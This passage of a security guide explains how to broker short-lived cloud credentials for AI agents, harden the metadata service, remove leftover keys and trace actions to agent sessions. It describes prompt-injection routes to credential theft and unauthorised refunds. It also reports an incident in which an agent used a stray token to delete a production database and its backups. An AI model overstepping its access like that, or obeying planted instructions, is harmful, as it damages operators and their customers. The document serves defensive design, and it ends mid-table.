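lifetime = the larger of the provider's minimum and (longest expected call + margin)

A photo might take two seconds to fetch, so a credential that lasts 30 seconds would be more than enough. But the minimum lifetime at AWS is 15 minutes, so all three of the shop's tools use that lifetime.

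A condition in the session policy can stop the credential from working sooner. If AWS issues the credential at 10:00, the broker can add this to the statement that allows the read:

```json
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-07T10:00:30Z" }
}
```

The credential remains valid until 10:15, but AWS denies requests to read the file after 10:00:30. At the fleet's 2,400 tool calls a minute, with a new credential for each call, there would be 36,000 unexpired credentials at any moment. The time condition would leave only about 1,200 of them usable.

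Some jobs need credentials that last longer. If an export of old orders takes 40 minutes, the broker can request 45 minutes for that call without raising the limit for every other call. The maximum depends on how the broker assumes the role. If it starts with a Pod Identity role and uses that to assume the tool roles, it can request at most an hour, because AWS rejects longer requests when a program uses one role's credentials to assume another.

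Even when tokens are short-lived, automatic renewal can turn approval for one read into standing access. Google's sample code for the program that uses a narrowed token includes a handler that fetches a new one whenever the old one expires. That is convenient for ordinary software, but in this design the broker must refuse to renew a token unless an allow decision still covers the call.

### Three ways to deliver the credential

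The broker can give the credential to the agent's own code, give it to a separate tool executor, or keep it and have a proxy add it to the outgoing request.

| Delivery | Who can read the credential | Added delay and failure | Protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own code | Anything in the agent's process, and possibly the model | Only the request to the broker | Any |
| Separate tool executor | The executor | One more internal request, and the executor can fail | Any that the executor supports |
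| Proxy | The proxy | An extra network hop on every request, and the proxy can fail or become a bottleneck | Easiest with web requests that carry a fixed key or token |

Delivering the credential to the agent's code is the simplest option because the code can use the cloud's normal libraries. But an agent with a shell tool can print its environment into the conversation, and an attacker could plant an instruction to do so. Narrowing the credential limits the damage to one ticket's files for a short time, which may be acceptable for low-value reads but is not acceptable for the refund queue.

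A separate executor keeps the credential out of the agent's process. It should run in its own pod, under its own service account, and return only the result of the call, with no connection details in its error messages. The separation fails if the executor runs shell commands or Python code that the model has written, because that code can read the executor's credential. Such code should run in a sandbox without credentials and send its requests through a separate component that holds them.

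A proxy, like the one Tailscale sells, suits that case because the program never holds a real credential. The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted web request to add the credential, so the program must trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read the full request and response.

The proxy also has to inspect each request before forwarding it. It must tie each credential to a fixed destination, or an attacker could have the proxy send the key to their own server. It must also compare the request's method, address and contents with the approved call. Without these checks, the proxy is another confused deputy, attaching a valid key to any request from an agent compromised by prompt injection.

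This method is harder to use with AWS because the caller signs each request. The signature covers the address, some of the headers and usually a hash of the contents, so the proxy can't just insert a key into a finished request. It has to make any final changes and then sign the request itself, using AWS-specific code. A library that only sends signed requests needs a dummy credential, and the proxy discards the signature made with it.

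Database connections are harder still for a proxy to handle because a program logs in once, using the database's own protocol, and then sends many statements over the same connection. The proxy would have to understand that protocol, log in on the program's behalf and read every statement. Many databases also check the password only at login, so an open connection can keep working after a short-lived credential expires. An executor can handle this more simply by opening a connection for one approved query and closing it afterwards.

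Delinea's *Credential brokering vs. runtime authorization* (2026) argues that hiding credentials isn't enough, because a proxy may record that a connection opened but not see the database statement, remote command or tool call inside it. The company describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental businesses. An agent working in a test environment hit an error, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

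Delinea concludes that PocketOS needed a product that checks every action, which is what Delinea sells. The incident supports removing leftover keys at least as strongly, since the agent couldn't have used a token it couldn't read. Still, Delinea's general criticism is fair when applied to a broker that approves a whole session at once. Delinea suggests a good test for any such product, which is to deny one tool call during a live session and see whether the rest of the session can continue.

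Separate executors are probably the best choice for the shop's attachments, order table and refund queue. A proxy would suit an outside service that accepts only a fixed key, such as a courier's tracking system.

### The Credential Broker for Agents draft

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a general design for the broker. Its central rule, which the target design shares, is that the policy decision point must never touch credentials and the *credential delivery point*, which issues them, must never make policy decisions. The decision point signs each approval, including the exact permissions and lifetime, and the delivery point accepts only these signed approvals.

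An agent requests access with a signed "envelope" that states the agent's identity, the service, the action, the permissions and the reason. The decision point must ignore the reason, which is included only to help investigators later, so a manipulated agent can't change the decision with a persuasive explanation.

The draft offers three types of credential access:

- **Proxy gateway.** The agent never receives the real credential, and the broker adds it to each request.
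- **Short-lived token.** The broker uses a stored credential to obtain a narrower temporary one, which the agent then uses directly. The draft recommends this as the main method.
- **Wrapped credential.** The broker gives the agent the real long-lived key and schedules its revocation. If the revocation fails, the key keeps working. The draft discourages this method except for old services with no alternative.

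Hartman's preferred method therefore puts a working credential in the agent's memory, although the draft's overview says agents never hold real credentials. The shop could keep his separation of decision and delivery but send the token to an executor instead of the agent. It could also replace the stored credential with workload identity federation.

The draft analyzes eleven threats and rates only the takeover of the delivery point as critical. Five of them bear most directly on the shop:

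| Threat | Proposed defense | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over the delivery point | Erase each stored key from memory immediately after use | The key is still in memory for a moment |
| Someone copies a token from the agent's memory | Tie the token to a private key | The thief may copy the private key too |
| Reviewers approve requests without reading them | Limit the number of requests and insert tests of attention | Technical measures can't fully prevent it |
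| An attacker combines the narrow credentials of several agents | Look for suspicious patterns across agents | A new installation hasn't yet learned what is normal |
| An agent goes around the broker | Block direct network access to the services | Some machines have weak network separation |

The last defense, blocking direct traffic between agents and services, conflicts with the recommended method, in which an agent calls the service directly with a short-lived token. The draft treats such a call as a form of bypass even when the token was legitimately issued. A filter that checks tokens on outgoing traffic might resolve the conflict, and the draft mentions one as an option. Using an executor avoids the conflict because the network can block the agent's pods completely and let only the executor through.

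The draft's token lifetimes also need adjusting for AWS. The draft lists AWS's role credentials as one way to issue tokens that last "seconds to minutes", and its sample request is for 60 seconds, but AWS's minimum is 15 minutes. A broker there would need something like the time condition shown earlier to end access sooner.

The draft is one person's proposal and reports no implementation or test results. It is an individual internet draft, so no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops many internet standards, has adopted it. Its intended status is only "informational", and its stated expiry date, September 30, 2026, has passed. Following the draft doesn't make a product compliant with any standard, but the draft is still a useful checklist for questioning a design.

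### Tokens that require a private key

Hartman's defense against copied tokens is a *sender-constrained token*, which works only for a caller that can prove it holds a particular private key. The draft uses a method called DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession:

1. The program that will use the token generates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. It sends the public key to the delivery point, which ties the new token to that key.
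3. For each request, the program signs a proof with the private key.
4. The service checks the token and the proof, and refuses the request if they don't match.

Someone who finds the token in a log or a copied message can't use it from another machine, because the private key never leaves the program. AWS's signed requests give less protection, because the token service sends the secret key along with the rest of the credential.

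The service has to support the check. If it doesn't, Hartman puts a proxy in front of it that verifies the proof and then adds the real credential, but this brings back the proxy's delays and protocol problems.

Microsoft is previewing a related restriction on Azure that ties a SAS to an identity instead of a key. According to Petri's *User-Bound User Delegation SAS in Azure Storage*, only the Microsoft Entra identity named in the token can use it, so copying the address alone doesn't give access. But if the agent's pod can sign in as that identity, an intruder in the pod can too.

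DPoP has the same limit. An intruder who can read the program's memory may copy the private key along with the token. Keeping the key in hardware prevents copying, but the intruder can still misuse the key where it is, as with the signing services described earlier. An attacker who plants an instruction needs even less access. If the instruction causes the agent to read the wrong file with a token the agent legitimately holds, the agent's own code signs a valid proof.

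## Removing the old credentials and testing the separation

The shop now has a broker, three tool roles and separate executors, but its agent pods still have all their old access. The order-table key is in their settings, they can get credentials for the node's role with one request, and Kubernetes has put a cluster token in each pod. An intruder could use any of these without going through the broker.

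### The order of migration

A planned migration should go in this order:

1. List every credential the pod can reach.
2. Move each use to the new path while the old credential still works.
3. Watch the logs for anything that still uses the old credential.
4. Disable the old credential.
5. Delete it after a period with no failures.

Blocking the old access first breaks every workload that still depends on it. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* warns that blocking the metadata service takes the node's role away from pods that don't yet have their own. The team may not know which pods those are, because AWS's libraries fetch the node's credentials automatically. HCLSoftware, for example, tells its customers on EKS to keep the service reachable from containers so that pods don't get stuck at start-up and the cluster can create storage volumes. A team that blocks first could discover such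 a dependency during an outage, and would probably reopen access for every pod to end it.

A key that may have leaked is an exception. The shop should disable it at once, even if that interrupts service.

For step 1, the places where programming libraries look for credentials make a good checklist. AWS lists access keys, identity tokens, saved sign-ins, container credentials, outside programs that supply credentials, and the metadata service. Inside the cluster, the command `kubectl auth can-i --list` shows what a service account may do, according to AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS*. The checklist also has to include secrets that can be used to obtain other credentials. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns that a fixed cloud key can undermine federation if its holder can use it to obtain identity tokens.

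For the shop's agent pods, the list might look like this:

| Credential | How the pod gets it | New path | How the shop closes the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-table access key | Environment variable | Broker and order-table role | Remove the variable, then disable and delete the key |
| Claude API key | Environment variable | Federation with Anthropic | Remove the variable, then disable and delete the key |
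| Node's role | Metadata service | Broker and tool roles | Block the service and remove the tool permissions from the role |
| Cluster token | A file that Kubernetes adds | None, because the agents don't manage the cluster | Turn off automatic mounting |

In step 3, the shop should watch the logs for at least as long as the gap between runs of its rarest job. If a reporting job runs once every 30 days, a randomly chosen week of logs has only a 7 in 30 chance, about 23%, of including it.

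Steps 4 and 5 are separate so that a mistake is easy to undo. On Anthropic's platform, an administrator can re-enable a disabled key, but deletion is permanent. Nobody can change a key's expiry date after the key is created, so an old key with no expiry date stays valid until someone disables or deletes it.

The shop has to keep the node's role, because a node can't run without it, but can remove the role's permissions for attachments, orders and refunds. An intruder would then gain much less if the metadata block failed. Most pods don't need all of the remaining permissions. AWS recommends giving a separate role to `aws-node`, the component that assigns network addresses to pods. Otherwise, the node's role holds that component's permissions, and any pod that can reach the role can use them.

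### A leftover key that overrides federation

Step 2 can appear to succeed without changing anything. Most cloud libraries look for credentials in a fixed order and use the first they find. If the old key comes earlier in that order than the new identity token, the program keeps using the old key, and every call works as before.

Anthropic's library checks five sources in this order:

1. credentials that the program passes in its code
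2. the variables `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN`
3. a configuration profile named in a variable
4. the federation variables
5. the active profile

Anthropic warns that a leftover API key "silently shadows federation". In *Anthropic Workload Identity Federation*, Davé, who works for Aembit, which sells access management for workloads, calls this override a "migration footgun".

The other clouds' libraries can behave the same way. AWS's PHP library checks for access keys in environment variables before it looks for an identity token. The order differs between AWS's libraries, so the shop has to check each one it uses. Google's libraries start with the file named in the variable `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS`, according to Google Cloud's *Application Default Credentials*. That file can hold either a federation configuration, which contains no long-lived key, or a service account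 key, which anyone who copies the file can use. A reviewer has to open the file to see which it holds.

A program can also fall back to a weaker source of credentials. If the settings for the identity token are missing, an AWS library may continue down its list of sources and get credentials for the node's role from the metadata service, so the call succeeds under the wrong identity. Once the shop has blocked the metadata service, the same mistake causes an error that someone can notice.

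The shop therefore has to check both whether a call worked and which identity made it. For Claude, `ant auth status` shows the credential source in use. For AWS, `aws sts get-caller-identity` returns the current principal. Both commands have to run inside the pod because a developer's laptop has different settings.

Anthropic's procedure for migrating without downtime uses this check twice. The administrator sets up federation alongside the old key and runs the command, which should still report the key. They then remove the variable everywhere it is set, including build systems and shell profiles, and run the command again. They delete the key only once the command reports federation.

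Removing the variable means deleting the whole entry. Anthropic notes that an empty value can still take its place in the order in which credentials are checked, and authentication then fails. Passing the federation settings in the code would also avoid this failure, since those settings override everything else, but it would leave the old key in the pod, where an intruder could read it.

### Closing the metadata service

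AWS explains that a pod with its own role can still request the node's credentials, even though AWS's libraries try the pod's role first. The shop can block these requests with two settings on each node, a network rule, or both.

The first setting requires version 2 of the metadata service. In version 1, a program gets its answer with a single request, while version 2 requires it to first request a temporary token with a different kind of web request, called a PUT, and then include that token in every later request. This metadata token is separate from the session token in an AWS credential. It lasts between one second and six hours, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. The service also rejects PUT requests that carry a header that proxies commonly add, according to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*.

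These steps mainly stop an attacker who can make a program fetch a web address but can't control the rest of the request. An attacker who can run code in the pod can send both requests.

The second setting, the *hop limit*, deals with that attacker. It caps the number of network hops that the reply to the PUT request may make, and can be set from 1 to 64, according to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*. A pod normally has its own network address, so the reply must travel one hop beyond the node to reach it. With a limit of 1, the reply stops at the node and the pod never receives a metadata token.

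Neither setting is enough by itself. If a machine requires version 2 but has a hop limit of 2, a pod can complete the exchange, as Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* also points out. If the hop limit is 1 but the machine still accepts version 1, the pod can use that version, which needs no token. AWS notes that a program may switch to version 1 automatically when its token request times out.

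New machines may not start with the right limit. Amazon Linux 2023 starts with a hop limit of 2 so that containers can reach the service. An account-wide default that requires version 2 also sets the limit to 2, according to AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*. The shop has to change the limit on its 20 existing nodes and in the template for new ones, or containers on the next node it adds will be able to reach the service.

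A network rule can block the metadata address for selected pods. This suits a gradual migration because the shop can start with the 40 agent pods, whereas the hop limit affects every ordinary pod on a machine. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* suggests blocking the whole range `169.254.0.0/16`, but that range includes the address of the local agent that Pod Identity uses, so a cluster with Pod Identity needs an exception. Machines that also offer the metadata service over IPv6 need a second rule for `fd00:ec2::254`.

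A pod with *host networking* can bypass these protections. It uses the node's own network address, so the reply doesn't need the extra hop, and network rules for pods often don't apply to it. AWS recommends forbidding untrusted pods from using host networking and enforcing this with an admission controller, a component that checks each pod's configuration before the cluster accepts it.

Turning off the metadata service completely would close even this gap, but AWS advises against it because some of the node's own software, such as the program that prepares a node for shutdown, depends on the service.

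According to SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices*, pods on Azure, DigitalOcean and Google Cloud, like those on AWS, can reach the metadata service by default, and it may contain the node's credentials. The hop limit is an AWS setting, so the guide recommends network policies and narrower permissions for the node.

### Tokens and secrets inside the pod

Kubernetes gives each pod a service account, even if the developer doesn't choose one, and normally mounts a token for it as a file. The pod can use that token to call the cluster's API server. By default, the token allows little more than reading general information about the cluster, but an administrator may have granted the service account more permissions. For example, the tokens that the intruder at Hugging Face requested for the storage driver had far-reaching permissions.

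AWS recommends turning off automatic mounting of service account tokens, with `automountServiceAccountToken: false`, for programs that don't call the cluster. This setting doesn't remove tokens that a pod's configuration requests explicitly, so the shop's agent pods keep the token they exchange with Anthropic, and the broker keeps the one it exchanges with AWS. Giving each application its own service account prevents permissions meant for one from reaching the others.

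Older clusters may hold tokens that never expire. Before version 1.24, Kubernetes automatically created a Secret containing a token for each service account. Newer versions issue tokens that expire, but according to AWS, an administrator can still create non-expiring tokens for programs outside the cluster. The inventory should include every Secret of the type `kubernetes.io/service-account-token`.

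To remove a key from environment variables and mounted secrets, the shop has to edit the pods' settings and restart them, because a running process keeps the variables it started with. It also has to delete the Secret that supplied the value and look for copies in container images, build systems and saved configuration files. It will probably miss some, so it has to disable the key at the provider too.

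### Corvic's vault experiments

Few public tests check whether an arrangement like this keeps credentials out of an agent's environment. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. The vault works like the credential-adding proxy described earlier. An agent's code names a "connector", such as one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests to that connector's address.

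The researchers ran both experiments on September 27, 2026, in the product's sandbox for Python code. They tested it as a black box, from inside the sandbox and without using knowledge of its internals. Each experiment had access to one connector, and the researchers wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand. The 16 probes covered seven domains:

| Domain | Probes | Expected result |
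|---|---|---|
| Credential sent only to the connector's own address | 5 | 5 |
| Environment of the running process | 2 | 2 |
| Files and mounted secrets | 2 | 2 |
| Unrelated services | 2 | 2 |
| Credential hidden from the calling code | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud metadata | 2 | 2 |
| Successful authenticated call | 1 | 1 |

In the GitHub experiment, the code called GitHub without supplying a credential and received an authenticated reply, which shows that the vault had added the credential. A search of 20 environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files found no secrets. The researchers also sent requests to three public services that return whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a credential. OpenAI's API returned an error saying that authentication was missing, so the vault hadn't sent GitHub's credential there.

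The other connector, for the economic data service FRED, didn't work. Its configuration had the vault send the key in a request header, but FRED requires the key in the address, so it rejected the request. The failure gave nobody access and leaked no secret. The researchers scored the security probes separately from whether connectors worked, so this failure isn't among the 16.

The lack of a successful call weakens the FRED experiment a little, because nothing confirmed that the vault was supplying a usable credential that could have leaked. The GitHub experiment had a successful call, so its negative results are more convincing.

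Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product in their own account, and they chose the probes themselves. They acknowledge that 16 probes can't establish how often the vault fails. Even if the probes had been a random sample of possible attacks, 16 successes would be compatible with a fairly high failure rate:

(1 − failure rate)¹⁶ = 0.05, so failure rate ≈ 17%

A vault that failed 17% of such probes would still pass all 16 about one time in twenty. The probes weren't a random sample, so the 17% limit doesn't apply to real attacks.

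The researchers left out some important attacks. They didn't test what happens when an approved address redirects a request to another address, when an attacker has taken over an approved service, or when many requests arrive at once. They searched for secrets by looking for common formats, which could miss an unusual one. A tester could avoid this by storing a dummy secret with a known value and searching for that value.

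The metadata probes were also narrow, covering only Google's service and version 1 of AWS's. Both timed out after six seconds, which suggests the sandbox had no route to either address at the time, but the researchers don't report trying to obtain a version 2 token.

Most importantly for the shop, they didn't test whether a policy would deny a forbidden call. They score connectors with excessive permissions among the highest of the remaining threats, because hiding a credential doesn't reduce its permissions. The experiments are a useful pattern for testing and show that one vault worked as intended in one configuration, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker.

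### Acceptance tests for the shop

The shop can use the same pattern and add tests for the policy and the cloud roles. It should run its tests with test orders and a copy of the refund queue that no payment program reads, because a failed test might otherwise send real money.

A refusal proves little unless a similar request succeeds. If the pod's network is down, every attempt to misuse a credential fails, and the shop appears secure. A misspelled role name has the same effect, because AWS refuses the exchange whatever the trust rule contains. For this reason, Kenney and colleagues included a successful call.

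Ideally, each refused request is paired with a successful one that differs in only one respect. AWS refuses the exchange when the agent pod attempts it but accepts it from the broker. A program on the node itself can obtain the metadata credentials that the pod can't. The original refund can go through after the broker refuses the altered one. The successful requests also show that logging works, so a missing entry for a denied request is unlikely to be a logging failure.

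To test the direct exchange, the tester should start a temporary pod under the `agent` service account with a token addressed to AWS. The agent pods' usual token is addressed to Anthropic, so AWS would refuse it even if a loose wildcard accepted the pods' subject. If AWS refuses the temporary pod's token for all three tool roles, while the broker's token works, the subject check is working.

The metadata test also has to include the PUT request for a token, because a request without a token may get an error even when the pod could have obtained one and then used it to get the credentials. Datadog's free Managed Kubernetes Auditing Toolkit checks whether pods can reach the metadata service.

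| Test | Expected result | Meaning of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed call:** a ticket reader requests the photo on ticket 5123 | The photo arrives, and AWS records the attachment role | The new path doesn't work, or an old credential is still in use; the refusals below prove little until this succeeds |
| **Denied call:** a refund agent proposes a refund to the account ending in 4471 | The decision point denies it, and the broker requests no credential | The broker acts before the decision or ignores it |
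| **Direct exchange:** a pod under the `agent` service account asks AWS for each tool role | AWS refuses all three requests | A trust rule is too loose, so agents can avoid the policy |
| **Metadata:** an agent pod requests a metadata token and then the node's credentials | The pod receives neither | The hop limit or network rule is missing, or the pod uses host networking |
| **Altered argument:** the tester changes an approved $45 refund to $450 before it reaches the broker | The broker refuses it and requests no credential | The approval isn't tied to the arguments |
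| **Another agent's credential:** one session submits another's approval, and the tester uses the credential for ticket 5123 to read ticket 5124 | The broker refuses the approval, and AWS refuses the read | Approvals aren't tied to sessions, or the session policy is missing or too broad |
| **Logs:** the tester compares the decision, broker and AWS logs | Every credential and cloud action matches one allow decision, and the denied calls have neither | Something is using a path that the shop hasn't found, or a log is incomplete |

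The test with another agent's credential can confirm that the credential for ticket 5123 doesn't give access to any other ticket. It doesn't test whether an intruder could copy that credential, which depends on how well the executor protects it.

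## Permissions and audit records when agents share an instance principal

The shop can match cloud actions to policy decisions only if the cloud's log shows which agent session made each request. The log doesn't show this in the shop's original arrangement, because every session uses the role of the node it runs on. This arrangement also gives most sessions access they don't need.

### How agents come to share an identity

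Sharing usually starts with a default setting or a convenient rule. In the simplest case, pods share the role of the node they run on. Oracle confirms that pods share its instance principals in the same way, and OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* advises customers on Oracle's managed Kubernetes to check which identity signs the request.

A matching rule can extend the sharing to many machines. Oracle customers divide their accounts into compartments, and Oracle's instructions for self-managed clusters include this rule for a dynamic group:

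```text
ALL {instance.compartment.id = '<worker-node-compartment-ocid>'}
```

The rule matches every machine in the compartment, including any added later for another purpose. An administrator can exclude individual machines by listing their identifiers, but has to remember to do so.

Rules can also match agents directly. In Oracle's *Getting Access to Generative AI Agents*, the rule `ALL {resource.type='genaiagent'}` puts agents in one group, and a policy lets that group read the secrets in a compartment. An agent created later for a different job would also match the rule. For data-loading jobs, the same instructions include a narrower rule that also checks the compartment. The shop should narrow any rule for agents in the same way.

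Agents also often share a service account, because all the pods in a deployment normally use the same one. According to Oracle A-Team, a blog by Oracle engineers, the cloud identifier of such a workload stays the same across restarts and changes only with the cluster, namespace or service account. The shop's 40 agent pods and their replacements would presumably all share one identifier.

The target design adds another shared identity, because all 400 sessions get their cloud access through the broker. The connector credential at Hugging Face was similar in that one identity served several clusters.

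Separate identities for agents still seem unusual. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent principals.

### Counting the unneeded permissions

A shared principal needs every permission that any of its users needs. In the shop, the refund agents need all three tools, so all 400 sessions get all three:

| Kind of session | Sessions | Tools each needs | Session-tool pairs needed | Pairs under a shared principal | Unneeded pairs |
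|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket readers | 200 | 1 | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| Order analysts | 160 | 2 | 320 | 480 | 160 |
| Refund agents | 40 | 3 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| All | 400 | | 640 | 1,200 | 560 |

unneeded pairs = sessions × tools in the shared set − pairs needed = 400 × 3 − 640 = 560

Nearly half of the access is therefore unneeded. Of the 560 unneeded pairs, 200 pair a ticket reader with the order table, and 360 pair a ticket reader or an order analyst with the refund queue. Forty sessions need the refund queue but 400 can reach it, so an attacker has ten times as many sessions to start from.

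An identity for each pod doesn't fix this if the pods hold different kinds of agents. A pod with nine ticket readers and one refund agent needs 12 pairs but gets 30. To ensure that no session has a tool it doesn't need, the shop has to sort its sessions into the 20, 16 and 4 pods described at the beginning and give each kind of pod its own service account.

The count still understates the problem because it includes each tool as a single permission. Suppose each of the 400 sessions is working on a different ticket. The attachment role can read all 400 tickets, so it allows 160,000 combinations of session and ticket, but the shop needs only 400. Giving each of the three kinds of agent its own identity would not reduce this number, since all three read attachments. Removing the other 159,600 combinations requires restricting each session to its own ticket, as the session policy described earlier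 does.

### Acting with another agent's access

Suppose a stranger sends a ticket reader a document with a hidden instruction to write to the refund queue. The agent code doesn't give ticket readers a refund tool, so the model can't do this with an ordinary tool call. But if the session also has a shell tool, the model can write a command that uses the node's role to send the message directly. AWS accepts the message because that role may write to the queue. Only the tool list kept the ticket reader from the refund queue, and that list doesn't limit what the role can do.

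Customers can reach each other's data in the same way. An agent working for one customer can read another customer's photo if it learns or guesses the file's name.

Separate service accounts help, but they don't fully isolate pods on the same node. AWS warns that containers are not a security boundary and that pods on one node share a kernel, the core of the operating system. Pods that can reach the metadata service may also be able to obtain the credentials of other pods' roles on that node. The shop can reduce this risk by putting its four refund pods on two nodes of their own, the ticket readers on ten others, and the order analysts on another eight. Even then, the isolation is incomplete because some node software, like the storage driver in the Hugging Face intrusion, has permissions across the cluster.

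### Two reads that look the same in the log

Suppose two sessions in one pod are working on ticket 5123. Session 117, a ticket reader, opens the photo to answer the customer. Two seconds later, session 352, an order analyst, opens the same photo and follows a planted instruction to send it to a stranger. The shop wants to know which session leaked it.

AWS's log service, CloudTrail, records reads of individual files only if an administrator has turned that logging on. If so, the two records look like this under the node's role:

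| Field | Session 117's read | Session 352's read |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:00:04 | 10:00:06 |
| Role | `shop-node` | `shop-node` |
| Role session name | The machine's identifier | The same identifier |
| Access key | The machine's temporary key | The same key |
| File | `tickets/5123/photo.jpg` | `tickets/5123/photo.jpg` |

Both agent sessions signed their requests with the same credential. The session number exists only in the shop's own software, so AWS could not record it.

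The records have different times, so an investigator could try to use those times to match them with the agent code's log. But each node makes two tool calls a second, so if the two logs' clocks can differ by up to a second either way, about four of the node's calls could match any one record. An intruder in the pod may also have altered the agent code's log.

Oracle's records have the same limit. Oracle logs the machine's identifier as the principal for each call. Machines in a dynamic group have the same permissions but appear separately in the log, while all agents on one machine appear under the same identifier.

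### Tracing a request back to its pod

With a cloud identity for the pod's service account, an investigator can get closer. Mitiga's *EKS Role Unchaining* (2024), by a company that sells cloud investigation software, gives a method for AWS:

1. Take the access key identifier from the record of the suspicious action.
2. Find the earlier record in which AWS issued that key.
3. Read the identity of the caller from that earlier record.

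With IAM roles for service accounts, the earlier record gives the namespace, the service account and the cluster's issuer. Pod Identity also gives the pod's name. Amazon's Kubernetes service attaches this information as *session tags*, which are labels on a cloud session, so the program in the pod can't choose the values. According to AWS, the tags cover the cluster, namespace, service account, and the pod's name and unique identifier. An administrator can't add custom tags.

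A Pod Identity association can't have both a session policy and session tags, because together they could exceed AWS's size limit. Narrowing permissions with a session policy therefore removes the tags from the log, although the session name still includes the pod's name.

Oracle's equivalent is workload identity, which it has extended to clusters that customers manage themselves. Oracle's audit log can then show which workload made a call. The setup still relies on another credential, because the program needs either a stored client secret or the node's instance principal to request the token exchange. Using the instance principal avoids storing a secret, but an intruder on the node who steals a pod's token already has the other credential needed to exchange it.

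These methods can trace a call no further than the pod. In the shop, that leaves ten agent sessions that could have made it. Once the broker makes the calls, the methods trace them to the broker's pod, which the shop already knew was their source.

### Labels for individual sessions

To distinguish agent sessions, the broker can open a separate AWS session for each allowed call and label it. AWS provides three kinds of label:

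- **Role session name.** The caller chooses it when assuming a role, and it appears in the record of every later request. It can have up to 64 characters.
- **Session tags.** A session can have up to 50, with values of up to 256 characters, according to AWS. Policies can test them, and they appear in the record of the request that opened the session. They disappear when the caller moves to another role, unless the caller has marked them as transitive.
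- **Source identity.** This label has 2 to 64 characters and appears in every later record. Nobody can change it during the session, and it carries over when the session's credentials are used to assume another role, as AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains.

The shop could put the agent session's identifier in the source identity and the policy decision's identifier in the session name. It would need both fields because a standard random identifier takes 36 characters, and two of them don't fit in one field. The two reads of the photo would then have different session names, such as `decision-8841` and `decision-8857`, and different source identities, such as `session-117` and `session-352`.

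The labels the broker can set depend on how it obtains the tool role. If it exchanges its Kubernetes token directly for the role, it can choose the session name, but AWS takes tags and source identity only from the signed token, and an ordinary Kubernetes token contains neither. To set those, the broker would have to obtain an initial role and use it to assume the tool role, or sign its own assertions that include them.

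If the broker first assumes an initial role, it also has to leave the source identity empty in that step. If the initial session has the source identity `broker`, every tool session inherits that value, and AWS denies any request to change it. The order table is in a second AWS account, so an administrator has to allow the source identity in both the broker's own permissions and the trust policy of the role in that account.

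Oracle has a comparable feature for tokens from outside issuers. According to Oracle A-Team, the token exchange can copy up to three claims from the incoming token into the new one, and access policies can test them. The three claims could be the agent type, the session and the decision, but Oracle's own Kubernetes example uses one of the three for the issuer's name.

### Labels that an agent can forge

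AWS doesn't check whether a source identity is true. If the agent pods could assume a tool role themselves, an intruder in a ticket reader could set the source identity to the name of a refund agent, and AWS would log the false name. The earlier rule that only the broker may assume tool roles therefore also protects source identities and tags, as long as only the broker has permission to set them. AWS lets an administrator restrict which tags a caller may set and which values it may give them.

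The broker also has to know which agent session each request comes from. The pod's token identifies only the pod, so the agent code has to supply the session number. A planted instruction can't change that number if the model doesn't supply it, but an intruder who runs commands in the pod can. If the broker checks the number against the shop's record of which sessions run in that pod, the intruder can impersonate any of ten sessions instead of any of 400. To prevent that too, the shop would have to run each session in its own pod.

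| Evidence | What it establishes | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Pod's identity | Which service account, and sometimes which pod, obtained the credential | Someone who controls the node or can create pods under that service account |
| Session name or tags | What the caller entered when it opened the cloud session | Anyone who may assume the role and set the label |
| Source identity | What the first caller entered, unchanged since | Anyone who may set it |
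| Decision identifier in separate logs | That an allow decision came before the credential and the action | Someone who controls the decision point, or several of the logs |

The decision identifier is the strongest evidence because different programs record it. The decision point logs it with the agent session, the user, the ticket and the exact call. The broker adds the identifier of the access key it received, the executor adds the result, and AWS logs the decision identifier as the session name. If an intruder controls only the broker and invents a decision identifier, the decision point's log has no entry for it.

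Audit logs can reliably trace actions to individual agent sessions only if the agent pods can't write to the logs and the broker doesn't reuse one session's credential for another. If a credential is reused, every action taken with it is logged under the first session's identifier. The message to the refund queue must also include the session identifier, because the program that sends the money uses its own identity when it reads the message later.

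Clouds can also log the human user when that user is an employee. When an application passes on an employee's identity from AWS's staff directory service, AWS logs that employee's identifier with every action the role takes. The shop's customers aren't in that directory, so the shop has to identify them through the decision and the ticket.

### Identity per agent type, per session or per task

The shop could create a cloud identity for each type of agent, each agent session or each task. The smallest task that needs separate access is a single approved tool call. More identities give better isolation, but someone has to create and delete them.

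Suppose an agent session lasts ten minutes on average. To keep 400 running, the shop starts 40 a minute, or 57,600 a day.

| One identity for each | Isolation | Permanent cloud identities | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent type | Separates the three kinds of agent, but not customers | 3 | When the shop retires a type |
| Agent session, with its own role | Separates customers, if each session also has its own pod | 400 at any time | 40 deletions a minute |
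| Tool call, with its own role | Also separates the calls within a session | 2,400 new ones a minute | 2,400 deletions a minute |
| Tool call, as a temporary session of a tool role | The same, if the broker sends the right session policy | 3 tool roles | None, because the credentials expire |

Permanent identities for sessions quickly reach the providers' limits. AWS (2026) raised its maximum from 5,000 to 10,000 roles per account on May 5, so the 5,000 mentioned earlier is out of date. The default is 1,000, and AWS approves increases up to the maximum automatically. If the shop created an identity for each session and never deleted any, it would reach these limits:

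| Identity | Limit | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
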